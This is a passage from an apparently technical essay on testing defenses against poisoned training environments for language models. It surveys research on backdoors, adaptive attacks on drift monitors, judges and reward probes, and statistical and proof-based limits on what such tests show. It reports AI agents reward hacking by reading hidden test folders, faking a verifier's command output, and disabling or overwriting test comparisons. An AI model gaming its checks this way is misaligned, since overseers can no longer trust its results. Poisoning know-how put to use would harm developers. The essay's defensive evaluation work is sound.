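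Trial runs can also take fairly little computing. The computing needed to train a model grows roughly in proportion to the model's size and the amount of training. A model a tenth as large, trained on a tenth of the tasks, needs about a hundredth of the computing, so 100 such trials would take about as much as one full run. Souly and colleagues reduced the computing needed by starting from a public model saved halfway through its training and continuing for a few hundred steps. But a contributor without access to the developer's actual model and data can't rehearse on them, however much computing is available.

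Testers who assume the attacker has unlimited computing can find out whether 200 tasks could ever be enough. They also need to test attackers with less computing to learn whether a defense increases the amount an attack requires. A check that forces a contributor to run 1,000 trials instead of ten is useful even if it eventually fails.

### Models that do the attacker's work

Language models now do some of the work that once required skilled people. In the Phantom Transfer experiments, Gemma-3-12B, a model that anyone can download, wrote one set of poisoned answers, and another model screened them. A person rating all 52,000 answers three times each, at ten seconds per rating, would need about 430 hours, or nearly 11 working weeks. Draganov and colleagues later made datasets for 30 public figures in a similar way, which would hardly have been practical by hand.

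Guo and colleagues used substitute models for a similar job, testing candidate samples. Without them, a person would have had to guess which samples another model would learn from.

People still invented the attack in both studies, but repeating an attack takes less skill than inventing one. Roesner and Kohno found this when they quickly designed two more poisoned benchmarks using lessons from the first five. Guo et al. and Draganov et al. have both published their code, so the next attacker can start from a working example.

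A developer should assume that an attacker has read the published work and can use current models to write, sort and check tasks. The testers should have the same help and record which models they used and how many hours people worked. A result from a team that worked for three months without such models may be of little use for predicting what one person could do with them a year later.

### A curve for each budget

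Instead of choosing one attacker, testers can vary one budget at a time, hold the others fixed, and plot how well the best poison does. Liu and colleagues' results for one kind of network playing the video game Pong give an example:

| Corrupted share of training | How often the trigger works | Score against an ordinary opponent |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | – | 18.9 |
| 1% | 33% | 18.8 |
| 2% | 35% | 18.8 |
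| 3% | 34% | 15.3 |
| 4% | 51% | 14.8 |
| 5% | 55% | 12.2 |

The attacker gains almost nothing by raising the poisoning rate from 1 to 3 percent. At 5 percent the trigger works more often, but the learner plays ordinary Pong noticeably worse, which a held-out check could catch. A curve for the developer's stack should also show how close each poison came to failing the checks.

Attack success sometimes rises steeply with the number of poisoned samples. In Boisvert and colleagues' fine-tuning experiment, 40 poisoned samples had no effect and 100 worked almost every time. Souly and colleagues saw a similar jump between 100 and 250 documents. A developer who tested only the smaller amount would have concluded that the model was safe. For some learning problems, though, the success rate stays flat at small budgets, however good the attack is.

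For the running example, the testers could try 50, 100, 200 and 400 poisoned tasks, with several training runs for each. To vary submissions, they could limit how often the attacker consults the checks, and to vary computing, they could limit how many trial runs the attacker makes. Labor is harder to vary, but they can record the best poison found after each week. Access has no natural scale, so they would compare a few realistic cases, such as a contributor who writes only task statements and one who also writes the tests.

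The curve for poisoned tasks can help the developer decide how much to buy from one source. Shejwalkar and colleagues found that limiting how much data each phone could contribute was a highly effective defense against bad data. If the preference for library A first becomes noticeable at 100 tasks, the developer could accept at most 50 from any one contributor. The limit would have to apply to the person who wrote the tasks, because otherwise someone could get 200 into the training set by selling 50 through each of four vendors.

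## Telling a strong defense from a weak attack

A test poison can fail because the checks stopped it or because the testers built a weak one, and the result looks the same either way. Roesner and Kohno, for example, had to remove one agent's standing instructions to learn why it had resisted a poisoned benchmark.

*Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues, 2022) compares the claim that a defense works to a mathematical theorem, because a tester has to show that no attack can succeed. A reader can reject a proof by finding one faulty step, without proving the theorem false. Likewise, a developer who learns that an attack was too weak should stop counting its failure as evidence for the defense, even if nobody has broken the defense.

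### Four results that give a weak attack away

The 2019 guide by Carlini and colleagues includes a checklist of common mistakes in testing image defenses. Four of its checks carry over to poisoned environments:

| What should happen | Test in the running example | Result that exposes a weak attack |
|---|---|---|
| The attack works without the defense | Train on the 200 poisoned tasks with only the contributor's tests deciding the reward | The model still picks library A about half the time |
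| A larger budget never hurts | Look for the best poison with 50, 100, 200 and 400 tasks | The preference for A falls as the number of tasks grows |
| An unlimited budget wins | Let the testers write all 10,000 tasks and ignore every alarm | The model still has no clear preference for A |
| An adaptive attack does at least as well as a static one | Run an older poison, designed before anyone knew the checks, against the same stack | The older poison does better |

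The second check holds because a tester with 400 tasks can poison 200 of them and leave the rest harmless. If the preference falls by more than chance would explain, the testers probably added more of the same poison and set off the drift monitor. They need to search again for an attack at the larger budget.

The third check, an attack without limits, is less conclusive for poisons than for images. An attacker who can change an image without limit can replace a cat with a dog, so failure proves that something is wrong with the attack. A poison can fail even without limits, because the model may never try library A or may learn only to use whatever is installed. Neither failure is evidence that the defense works. Fine-tuning the model directly on solutions that use A would at least show whether the testers' counting program can detect a preference for A.

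The fourth check is needed because the attacker can submit the old poison again. Carlini and colleagues advise comparing attacks case by case, because averages can hide weaknesses. Suppose an old poison design instils payloads 1 to 4 out of ten, and a new one instils payloads 3 to 8. The new design instils only six payloads, but the stack is vulnerable to eight because the attacker can use either design.

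The guide also suggests doubling the attacker's effort to see whether the attack improves. If trying 24 versions of the poison produces a stronger attack than trying 12, the testers stopped too early.

Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, automated several checks of this kind for attacks that follow a gradient. One check detects an attack that finds a working image, keeps searching, and returns a later image that doesn't work. Pintor and colleagues found this bug in the four most widely used Python libraries for such attacks. A team that reports its last poison instead of its best makes the same mistake. Another check flags an attack that beats a substitute model but not the real target, which often means the substitute left out part of the defense.

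These checks detect only known mistakes. Carlini and colleagues call their list "neither necessary nor sufficient", and Pintor and colleagues warn that a stronger attack may succeed even when none of their indicators detects a problem.

### A weakness planted on purpose

Testers can also try their attack on a defense they know can be beaten. Zimmermann and colleagues built such a test for image classifiers. Around one image, they draw two groups of random points, some close to it and others at the limit of how far the attacker may change it. They then replace the defended network's last layer with one trained to tell the groups apart, and leave the rest of the network unchanged. Every point at the limit is now a successful attack by construction, so an attack method that can't find one is too weak.

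The original attacks on 11 of 13 published defenses failed this test. Later work had already broken nine of those 11 defenses, and stronger attacks broke the other two. Zimmermann and colleagues also measured how often random guessing succeeds, because passing the test is weak evidence of a strong attack if guessing can pass too.

A developer could do something similar with a copy of the stack. For example, the copy's drift monitor might ignore solutions to any task that mentions time zones, so a strong preference confined to those tasks raises no alarm. The developer first confirms that a known poison gets through. The testers then attack the copy with their usual methods and full access to its code, but nobody tells them it has a hole. If they miss the hole, their failure to get past the real stack is little evidence that its defenses are strong.

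An attack can pass such a test while ignoring the detector if the detector flags very little. Zimmermann and colleagues therefore add an inverted test, in which the attack has to find an image that the detector flags. Testers of a drift monitor could similarly aim for drift just below the threshold in one run and just above it in another. If they can do both on purpose, they probably understand the monitor.

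### The training runs a test needs

Each poisoned environment needs a clean twin, an otherwise identical copy without the poison. In the running example, the twin has the same date-handling task, but both libraries are available and the tests accept either. Leaving out the 200 tasks instead would also remove practice in handling dates, which could itself change which library the model prefers.

The testers then train models under four conditions:

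| The contributor's 200 tasks | Language-model judge | What the runs show |
|---|---|---|
| Clean twins | Off | How often the model picks A without poison |
| Clean twins | On | False alarms, and any harm the judge does to ordinary learning |
| Poisoned | Off | Whether the poison works at all (the positive control) |
| Poisoned | On | How the poison does against the whole stack |

In this example, the held-out checks and the drift monitor only observe the model, so testers can record both in every run, let training continue after an alarm, and work out later what would have happened without them. The judge affects the reward, so testing without it takes separate runs. The contributor's tests stay on in every run because the model needs some source of reward.

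A poison designed to avoid the drift monitor will be weaker than it could be when the monitor is off. To learn how much the monitor contributes, the testers have to turn it off and design a new poison without trying to avoid it, then do the same for the judge and the held-out checks. They may also need to remove two checks together, because if the judge and the monitor catch the same poisons, removing either one alone changes nothing.

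The positive control has to match the developer's real setup in everything except the checks. Suppose the developer's software installs a standard set of packages, including both date libraries, before each task. The poison would then fail even though no check stopped it. The positive control would fail too, so the testers would know to look for a cause outside the stack. They could also try a poison that others have shown to work, such as the RLVR backdoor of Guo and colleagues, to see whether their training setup can reproduce a known result.

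Every condition needs several runs with different random seeds, which are starting values for the random choices in training. Suppose the preference for A typically varies by 5 points between runs on identical tasks. With one run per condition, the difference between two conditions then varies by about 7 points, so a real effect of 10 points is easy to miss. With five runs per condition, the difference between the averages varies by about 3 points. Alotaibi and Ahmed's repeated runs without safeguards served the same purpose for jailbreaks.

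Five runs under each of the four conditions make 20, and testing the three redesigned poisons would take another 15. If each run used 1% of the compute of a full training run, all 35 would use about a third of the compute of one full run, not counting the search for the poisons.

### Counting successes and false alarms

An attack succeeds in a run if the payload is present and no check has raised an alarm. The testers should define both conditions before they see results. They might call the payload present if the model picks A at least 10 percentage points more often than models trained on the clean twins. An alarm should be an event that would make an engineer stop and investigate. A judge rejecting an occasional solution doesn't count, but the developer might decide that rejecting half of one contributor's solutions does.

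If a run produces neither the payload nor an alarm, the judge may have blocked the poison, or the poison may never have worked. The testers can tell which from the positive control.

Testers also have to choose when to look for the payload. *Defending Against Dormant Poisoning Attacks Across Language and Multimodal Agents* (2026) includes an attack whose harmful behavior stays hidden until someone fine-tunes the model further. Testers who measured only the newly trained model would wrongly record that attack as a failure. The developer should therefore measure the payload again after any later training the real model will go through.

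A stack of checks that flags every delivery catches every poisoned one, so testers have to report the false alarm rate alongside the attack's success rate. If each of the four checks flags 5 percent of honest deliveries, and these false alarms are independent, the stack flags about 19 percent of honest deliveries. If one delivery in 100 is poisoned and the stack catches 90 percent of those, 1,000 deliveries produce 9 true alarms and about 184 false ones.

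A developer can reduce false alarms by loosening the thresholds, but the checks then miss more poisons. For defenses that reject inputs, Carlini and colleagues recommend a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which shows the share of attacks caught and the share of clean inputs flagged at every threshold.

Testing only on clean twins may make the false-alarm rate look too low. Many honest repositories have only one date library installed, and a check that looks for a missing library would flag them. The testers should also include ordinary tasks of this kind.

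### Flaws that record their own use

A tester has to know what the model did, and another language model may judge this wrongly. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by planting flaws in text games and automatically recording when a model uses one. Some games, for instance, have a hidden file that contains the answer, and the software logs a hack whenever the model opens it. The hack rate is the share of trajectories, each made up of one or more consecutive games, in which the model uses at least one planted flaw. Across 12 models, the average rate ranged from 8.5 to 28.5 percent.

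Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, applied the method to 89 realistic coding and terminal tasks. They put the reference solution and the tests in a folder called "admin" and logged every access. They then tried different warnings in the prompt:

| Warning in the prompt | GPT-5.6 Sol | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.5% | 47.7% |
| The task may contain a vulnerability, which the model should avoid | 15.9% | 59.8% |
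| Don't read the admin folder | 0% | 16.3% |

Every flag corresponds to a real access, but the software can't detect flaws that nobody planted. Roth, Bercovich and Efroni therefore treat their rates as lower bounds on reward hacking. The flags also don't show intent. The note in the folder described the files without telling the model to stay out, and in one run without a warning, Claude Opus 5 openly reported that it had read the tests.

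Someone testing a monitor can use a log like this as the correct answers. If the log contains 100 attempts that opened the folder and the monitor flags 70 of them, the monitor missed 30, and nobody has to debate whether a particular attempt was a hack.

A tester of poisons could keep a similar log, recording for each group of attempts whether correct solutions with A passed while otherwise correct solutions with B failed. If this never happened, the poison put no pressure on the model. If it happened often but the model's preference didn't change, the model was under pressure but either didn't learn from it or learned only to use what was installed. Testers could use either result to identify which part of the attack to repair.

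Testing with only one kind of planted flaw gives incomplete evidence about a defense. Roth, Bercovich and Efroni also ran four of their models on two other tests of reward hacking. The models hacked 78 to 100 percent of the tasks on one test and at most 2 percent on the other. Similarly, testers who try only the library preference may learn little about how the stack handles other payloads.

### A detector's score on fixed transcripts

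Developers may judge a monitor by its score on a public benchmark. *RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) combined material from 11 public datasets on reward hacking. It asked six language models to read 5,021 prompts and responses and estimate how likely each response was to be a hack.

The best model, Qwen 3.5 Flash, had an AUROC (area under the ROC curve) of 0.962, meaning that it scored a random hack above a random clean response about 96 percent of the time. That is a strong result, but it doesn't show where to set the alarm threshold. At the same threshold, false-positive rates ranged from 2.2 percent for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite to 35.3 percent for GPT-5 Nano. Even at 2.2 percent, a monitor checking eight clean attempts at each of 10,000 tasks would raise 1,760 false alarms.

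The average also hid lower accuracy in the setting closest to coding environments. On two datasets of long tool-use transcripts, the four strongest detectors with complete results were 10.7 to 15.9 points less accurate than on the other datasets. Quan and colleagues caution that these two datasets differ from the others in several ways, so tool use may not be the cause.

They also trained a small detector on five datasets at a time and tested it on the sixth. Its AUROC improved on five of the six held-out datasets but fell by 0.14 on the other. A detector trained on known poisons could similarly get worse at recognizing a new kind.

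The benchmark is a static attack because nobody wrote its transcripts to fool the six detectors. Quan and colleagues leave to future work any tests against models that try to evade detection. A high score is a good reason to include a detector in the stack, but testers still have to attack the detector. The benchmark also covers only reward hacking, so it doesn't test whether a detector can catch a preference for library A, which isn't a hack.

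### Reading one defense against the list

*Bait* (Huang, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) tests a defense for companies that train models on their customers' environments. A malicious customer supplies harmful requests and a reward function that favors harmful answers. The company controls the training but can't see how the customer calculates the rewards.

The company uses bait to test the reward function. It secretly replaces six answers in a group of 24 with openly harmful ones written by another model. If the customer's software gives these six an average reward at least as high as that of the other 18, the company reverses the sign of every reward in the group. The bait answers don't enter the training update.

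The researchers ran an undefended control. Before training, the model's average harmfulness score was 6.75. After training with 20 percent of the prompts drawn from the harmful set, it was 28.6 without the Bait defense and 6.8 with it. When they increased the share of harmful prompts, the undefended score rose, as it should, and the defended score stayed low.

The control was less convincing on some other models. On Qwen3-VL-8B, the attack scored only 11.2 without a defense, so Bait had little to prevent when it lowered that score to 7.0.

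Huang and colleagues used three seeds and reported the spread, which was sometimes large. When they mixed the attack with an online-shopping task, the defended score was 22.0 ± 14.0, compared with 61.1 without Bait. If the 14.0 is a standard deviation, at least one of the three runs scored about 30 or more.

They also reported that Bait missed fewer than 10 percent of harmful groups but, early in training, wrongly flagged about 75 percent of honest ones. The model still learned the honest tasks about as well as it did without Bait, because most false alarms came from groups in which every answer earned zero. Such groups teach the model nothing whether or not the company reverses the rewards. The same false-alarm rate would be unworkable if an engineer had to investigate each flagged group.

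Huang and colleagues did build an attack against their own probe. They call it Excision. The customer's software assumes that the answers with the highest rewards are bait and changes their rewards to zero. At its best setting, this raised the share of harmful groups that Bait missed from about 5 to 30 percent. The table compares the harmfulness scores:

| Bait answers in each group of 24 | Ordinary attack | Excision |
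|---|---|---|
| 0 (no defense) | 28.6 | 18.9 |
| 1 | 6.1 | 13.7 |
| 6 (default) | 6.9 | 6.2 |
| 12 | 8.4 | 7.2 |
| 18 | 10.0 | 9.4 |

Excision did better than the ordinary attack only when there was a single bait answer. With no defense, it did a little over half as much damage as the ordinary attack, because it also removed the reward from many of the model's own harmful answers. By the 2019 checklist, excision is a weak attack. The result shows that one way of evading the probe is self-defeating, but it gives little reason to think a better one would fail.

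Huang and colleagues argue that attackers can't reliably tell the bait from the model's own answers. But Excision uses only the rewards, while the customer's software receives the full text. Since another model writes the bait, attackers might be able to recognize it by its wording. Huang and colleagues leave other adaptive attacks to future work, and one that checks the wording seems an obvious candidate.

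A similar probe could help with the date libraries. The developer would submit two correct solutions to each task, one using library A and the other using library B, and compare their rewards. This would reveal both tests that reject B and repositories in which B is missing. But it would also flag many repositories that haven't been poisoned.

### Whether the field can still run such tests

In *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that security problems became harder to define, solve and evaluate when researchers moved from image classifiers to language models. They list seven difficulties and check six research areas against them. Only the area of poisoning and backdoors has all seven.

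Some of these difficulties have at least partial answers. Rando and colleagues point out that attackers may want outcomes that are vague and hard to measure, such as harmful content or misinformation. A marker payload avoids this problem because a program can count it. They also say that clean baselines are unaffordable when one training run can cost millions of dollars. But environment poison enters during reinforcement learning, so the poisoned runs and their clean twins can start from the same partly trained model. The testers can also use small models and check the result with one pair of full-size runs.

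Rando and colleagues note that later stages of training can overwrite a poison. The developer can measure the payload after each stage, which requires more compute but no new method.

Nobody has a good way to optimize over poisons for language models. Outsiders also can't reproduce a test if the company keeps its stack secret or changes the model without notice. It can save fixed versions for its own testers, but readers of the results have to trust the company.

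A dangerous payload may also be harder to instil than a marker payload. Developers explicitly train models against most dangerous behaviors, as Rando and colleagues observe, but not against using a date library. The testers could add a second payload that the model normally resists, such as skipping certificate checks, and confine the experiment to an isolated computer.

Rando and colleagues recommend narrow, well-defined problems for scientific work, and a library preference in 200 of 10,000 tasks is one. They also acknowledge that a clear definition doesn't make a problem easy, as a decade of work on altered images has shown.

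## What surviving an adaptive test establishes

Suppose the testers build 30 separate poisons for the running example, knowing the design of the checks but not their code. None of the poisons makes the model pick library A more than 65 percent of the time without setting off an alarm. The developer would like to conclude that the stack is secure against poisoned environments, but that takes four more premises:

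1. The testers' attacks were close to the best that anyone could make within the same limits.
2. The threat model covers what real attackers would do.
3. The testers made enough attempts to rule out luck.
4. The stack, the model and the training run in the test match the ones the developer really uses.

### A case against each premise

Nearly all of the image defenses that Tramèr and colleagues broke had survived adaptive tests by their own designers, whose attacks were far from the best available. The designers of twelve defenses accepted that the new attacks worked, and the thirteenth team didn't reply. Good standard tools can also miss attacks that work. *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses* (2021) describes a program that assembles an attack for each defense from parts of earlier adaptive attacks. The researchers compared it with AutoAttack, then the leading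 automatic test, on 24 defenses. On ten of them, the program found between 3 and 50.8 percent more images that fooled the classifier than AutoAttack did.

A threat model can leave out a simple attack. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* describes a task in which an agent had to set up a virtual display with three screen resolutions. The verifier ran a standard command that lists the available resolutions. One agent replaced that command with a script that printed the three expected answers. The check would have caught a badly configured display, but its author had not considered that an agent might tamper with the command.

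Roesner and Kohno's experiments provide a case against each of the other two premises. The export-option benchmark worked in only one of two identical runs, so a single run could easily have missed it. The certificate benchmark failed in one agent but succeeded in two others that used the same model.

### Why one success outweighs many failures

A single poison that gets through proves that the stack can fail, but no number of failed poisons proves that it can't, because the next one might be better. Herley (2016), in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, explains that security is a claim about the future, so no observation can confirm that a break-in will never happen. Herley had used a password of six lowercase letters at a large online retailer for fifteen years without trouble. This doesn't show that the password is safe, since an attacker may not have guessed it yet.

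Failed attacks still count for something, and how much depends on how likely the testers were to find a hole if there was one. Suppose the developer starts out thinking there is an even chance that the stack has a hole a contributor could use. Bayes' rule gives the chance that remains after the stack survives the test:

| Chance that the testers would find an existing hole | Chance of a hole after they find none |
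|---|---|
| 20% | 44% |
| 50% | 33% |
| 80% | 17% |
| 95% | 5% |

A single success would raise the second figure to 100 percent in every row. The developer can estimate the first column by planting holes and counting how many the testers find, though planted holes may be easier to find than ones nobody has thought of.

The asymmetry also makes checks hard to remove. To refute the claim that the language-model judge is necessary, someone would have to identify a stack that is secure without it, and nobody can observe that a stack is secure. Herley warns that defensive measures therefore accumulate, with no way to discard the useless ones. A developer can at least set a measurable goal, such as keeping the preference for library A below 65 percent against a fixed set of attacks, and test whether the stack still meets it without the judge. But Herley points out that a system can meet all its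 goals and still be vulnerable to an attack those goals don't cover.

*Guarantees in Security* (2024) draws on the philosophers Karl Popper and Imre Lakatos to argue that security claims should develop through counterexamples, as scientific theories and mathematical theorems do. When a poison succeeds, the developer should therefore revise the claim as well as repair the check. If the poison worked only because the contributor knew the drift threshold, the old claim may still hold for contributors who don't know it.

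### What zero successes allow

If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, the chance that all *n* fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5 percent:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

Any higher success rate would have produced at least one success more than 95 percent of the time.

| Attempts, all failures | 95% upper bound on the success rate |
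|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 6 | 39% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |

For more than 30 attempts, 3/n is a good approximation. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended it to surgeons, who might otherwise read too much into a short series of operations without complications.

The developer has to count distinct poison designs rather than training runs. If the testers had designed only six poisons and trained five models on each, they would have 30 runs, but the upper bound for the designs would be 39 percent instead of 9.5 percent. Five runs of one poison show how reliably that poison fails, but provide little evidence about a different design. The same is true of 30 small variations on one idea.

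### The average poison and the best one

Even with 300 independent designs, the bound applies to the average success rate of poisons made the way the testers made theirs, but an attacker needs only the best design. Suppose that one of 1,000 possible designs always works and the rest never do. A design picked at random would have a 0.1 percent chance of working, so testers who picked that way would see 300 failures in a row about 74 percent of the time. Their upper bound of 1 percent would be correct, but a contributor who found the working design would succeed every time.

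Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, measured how large this difference can be. They trained agents to drive a simulated car without hitting a wall, and others to keep a simulated humanoid robot standing. They then counted how many episodes it took to find a starting condition that led to a crash or a fall. The table gives the median of five agents on each task:

| How the testers chose the starting conditions | Driving | Humanoid |
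|---|---|---|
| At random | 1,000 | 110,000 |
| With a program that predicts failures | 5 | 33 |

One of the humanoid agents, trained for 300,000 episodes, fell about once every 110,000 episodes. By the formula above, showing with 95 percent confidence that its failure rate was no higher than that would take about 330,000 episodes without a fall, more than it was trained for. But a search for hard starting positions could make such an agent fall within a few dozen episodes.

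The final agents failed too rarely for a predictor to learn much from their failures, so Uesato and colleagues trained it on records of the same agents from earlier in training, when they failed more often. The predictor then rated a batch of random starting conditions, and the testers ran only the one it rated most likely to cause a failure. They repeated this with new batches until the agent failed. Simply replaying starting positions from falls during training took a median of 10,000 episodes to find a failure on the humanoid task. That resembles testing a stack with old poisons, which is better than choosing at random but far worse than a targeted search.

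The method depends on the earlier agents failing in ways related to how the final agent fails. Testers could similarly practice with poisons on a weakened stack, for example one with a looser drift threshold, to learn which designs get through most easily. They would then try only the most promising designs on the full stack. If these failed, that would be much better evidence that the defenses work than the same number of failures with random designs, although an unrelated design might still succeed.

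### What a proof can add

A successful attack gives a lower bound on the worst damage an attacker could do. A certificate is a mathematical proof that gives an upper bound, and it covers any attack that fits its assumptions, including ones invented later, so the worst possible damage under those assumptions lies between the two bounds.

Bose and colleagues developed certificates against dynamic attackers. Their learner updates its parameters θ after each data point. With probability ε the point comes from an attacker who has seen the whole history of the training and can send any point from an allowed set. Otherwise the point is honest. The attacker wants a loss ℓ(θ), which measures the damage, to be as high as possible on average over the long run. For any function λ of the parameters, they prove that

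average loss ≤ max { E[λ(θ′)] + ℓ(θ) − λ(θ) }

where θ′ stands for the parameters after the next update and E for the expected value. The maximum covers all possible parameters θ and all points the attacker may send.

The proof works because changes in λ average out over time. If the quantity in braces never exceeds some number *c*, the loss at each step is at most *c* minus the expected rise in λ. Since λ is bounded, its average rise per step approaches zero, so the long-run average loss is at most *c*.

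Take a learner that estimates an average by moving a tenth of the way toward each new value. The honest values are all 0, and the attacker can send anything between −1 and 1, with probability 2 percent. The loss is |θ|, the distance of the estimate from 0. Choose λ(θ) = 10|θ|. After one update, the expected distance is at most

0.9|θ| + 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.9|θ| + 0.002

so the expected value of λ is at most 9|θ| + 0.02. Adding |θ| and subtracting 10|θ| leaves 0.02. Over the long run, no attacker can keep the estimate more than 0.02 away from the truth on average, however cleverly it reacts. A different λ can give a much worse bound. With λ = 0, for example, the formula shows only that the distance is at most 1, which was obvious from the start.

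Bose and colleagues calculated certificates for estimating averages and for linear classifiers that tell two kinds of image apart, such as the digits 1 and 7, with 1 to 5 percent of the data poisoned. Their attacks on the classifiers consistently did less damage than the certified maximum. The researchers also used the certificates to choose training settings that limit an attacker, such as the learning rate and the strength of a penalty on large weights.

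Their experiment closest to language-model training used a reward model, which scores answers for qualities such as helpfulness. A fixed language model, BERT, turned each answer into a list of numbers, and the learner fitted only a linear function to those numbers.

RLVR is a long way from having such a proof. The developer would have to find the maximum over every possible setting of a language model's weights, and each update depends on attempts the model writes itself. It is also unclear how a proof could describe the set of tasks a contributor may submit. Bose and colleagues leave deep learning to future work.

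Their bound is also an average over time, but a developer releases the model as it is at one moment. In the example, a single value of 1 from the attacker moves the estimate from 0 to 0.1, five times the long-run bound, before honest values pull it back. A contributor who could place tasks near the end of training might exploit this.

### When a small budget is enough

Some learning problems resist poisoning even when the learner has no special defense. *When Can You Poison Rewards?* (Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues, 2026) identifies them in a simplified setting called a linear Markov decision process. In this setting, a list of numbers called features describes each action in each situation. The reward and the probability of each next situation are linear functions of those features.

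The attacker can change each reward before the learner sees it, and wants the learner to follow a target policy, which specifies an action for every situation. A problem is attackable if the learner ends up following the target policy in nearly all episodes while the total change to the rewards, divided by the number of episodes, shrinks toward zero.

To find out whether a problem is attackable, Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues look for a set of false rewards that meets three conditions:

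- In every situation the target policy reaches, the target action is worth more in the long run than any other action, by a margin of at least ε.
- The target actions keep their true rewards.
- The false rewards are a linear function of the features, with coefficients of limited size.

The problem is provably attackable exactly when the largest possible ε is above zero. The attacker then has to alter rewards only when the learner departs from the target policy. Since the target looks like the best policy, any learner that reliably improves will depart from it less and less often. If ε cannot be above zero, the attacker has to keep altering rewards for as long as training lasts, at least against one standard learning algorithm.

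Suppose a learner chooses once among three actions that share a single feature, with values 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, and the true reward equals the feature. The attacker wants the learner to choose the middle action. The false rewards have to be a multiple of the feature, and keeping the middle reward at 0.4 fixes that multiple at 1. The third action's reward is still 0.6, so the best margin the attacker can give the middle action is −0.2, and the problem is robust. If each action had a separate feature, the attacker could cut the other two rewards to 0, and the middle action would lead by 0.4.

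Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues tested the theory on learned linear approximations of three standard control tasks, such as balancing a pendulum. When the theory predicted that an attack would work, the learner adopted the attacker's policy in 97 to 100 percent of cases. When it predicted failure, the attack failed in 88 to 93 percent of cases. The approximations varied between attempts, so the same task could be attackable in one and robust in another. The researchers caution that a prediction for the linear version may not hold for the original task.

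This threat model doesn't fit the contributor in the running example. The contributor leaves library B out of the repositories, which changes the situations in which the model learns but none of the rewards. The attack therefore has size zero by this measure, and the theorem doesn't cover it.

### Harm that the certificate leaves out

A certificate limits only the loss it is stated for. Suppose a developer could prove that no contributor with 2 percent of the tasks can lower the held-out pass rate by more than 3 points. A model that solves every task but always picks library A would still satisfy this certificate, so even a correct proof would offer no protection against that payload.

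Security proofs in cryptography have similar limits. When NIST, the US standards agency, was choosing a new encryption standard in the late 1990s, the designers of a candidate, DFC, offered proofs that it resisted certain kinds of attack. According to *Status Report on the First Round*, critics applied attacks that the proofs' mathematical model did not cover to ciphers of this type, including reduced versions of DFC. The designers maintained that the proofs added value but conceded that provable security is "not a panacea outside its domain of applicability."

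*Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* cites the Shadow Attack, which Ghiasi and colleagues designed to break image defenses that come with certificates, or proofs of robustness. A correct proof holds for every alteration it covers, so an attack like this has to exploit something the proof left out.

The developer could instead certify the choice of library, but would first have to think of checking it. Applying differential privacy, the property behind the Thresholdout method, to training avoids this problem. The developer adds noise so that no single task has much influence on the result, which limits how much an attacker can change the probability of any outcome, including ones nobody has thought to measure. Bose and colleagues note that differential privacy can give guarantees against poisoning in some limited settings.

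The limit weakens quickly as more tasks are replaced. If replacing one task can multiply the probability of an outcome by at most eᵃ, replacing 200 can multiply it by up to e²⁰⁰ᵃ. Keeping that factor below 1.1 requires *a* to be under about 0.0005. Practitioners usually consider a value of 1 strong, but with 200 tasks that allows a factor of e²⁰⁰, which is too large to be a useful limit. Adding enough noise to reach 0.0005 would probably keep the model from learning much from the unpoisoned tasks.

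### How long a result lasts

Test results go out of date because both attacks and defenses change. Athalye and colleagues compare running a final adaptive attack to scoring a model on its test data. By the same logic, a developer who uses a successful poison to repair the defenses needs a new attack to evaluate the repair.

Attackers also gain access to better models. The October 2026 verifier-hardening study tests whether repairs made with a weaker model hold up against stronger ones, though it concerns reward hacking rather than planted flaws.

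The researchers move each verifier into a separate sandbox and copy across only the files it needs to score. They then have a model, GPT-5.6 Luna for most of the tasks, play both a hacker, which reads the verifier's code and tries to earn the reward without doing the task, and a fixer, which patches the flaw the hacker used. The researchers accept a patch only if known honest solutions still pass, a model starting afresh can still solve the task, and a review finds that the patch hasn't weakened the checks. The hacker then attacks the patched version, and the process repeats for up to 15 rounds.

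Three stronger models attacked the results. The table shows how often Claude Opus 5 succeeded on 102 tasks from Terminal Bench, a benchmark of command-line work, and how often its honest attempts passed:

| Stage | No help | Given published exploits | Given the verifier's code | Honest attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 69.9% | 95.4% | 99.3% | 93.1% |
| Separate sandbox | 30.1% | 18.3% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
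| After 2 rounds | 18.3% | 10.5% | 76.8% | 92.8% |
| After 5 rounds | 13.1% | 7.2% | 72.9% | 91.8% |
| After 15 rounds | 12.1% | 5.2% | 63.1% | 91.2% |

The repairs clearly helped against a stronger model and did little harm to honest work. But they protected much better against an attacker who had not seen the verifier's code. A developer who tried only published exploits would have reported an attack success rate of about 5 percent, while an attacker with the code succeeded 63 percent of the time. When the researchers withheld the code from the hacker during the repairs, Opus 5 with the code later succeeded 91 percent of the time.

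Repeated rounds of testing and repair also worked better than repairing many exploits at once. The researchers collected up to 15 exploits against one unchanged version and repaired them together, using the same safeguards on patches. Opus 5 still succeeded 83 percent of the time with access to the code, compared with 63 percent after 15 rounds.

A repair can create a new target, as happened in a task to fix a bug in the astronomy library Astropy. The hacker disabled the function that the verifier used to compare numbers. The fixer wrote a separate comparison function, and the hacker overwrote it. After the fixer built the comparison directly into the tests, the hacker faked answers, skipped tests and made the program exit early, and the fixer added a patch after each attack. Opus 5 failed in all three attempts on the final version but succeeded in all three on a version repaired only once.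 Testing any earlier version would have revealed little about the next one.

Three attempts per task are also very few. Before hardening, Opus 5 could exploit 295 tasks across the study's three benchmarks without help. After hardening, it failed all three attempts on 201 of them. Three failures leave an upper bound of 63 percent on the success rate for any single task, so some of the 201 are probably still exploitable.

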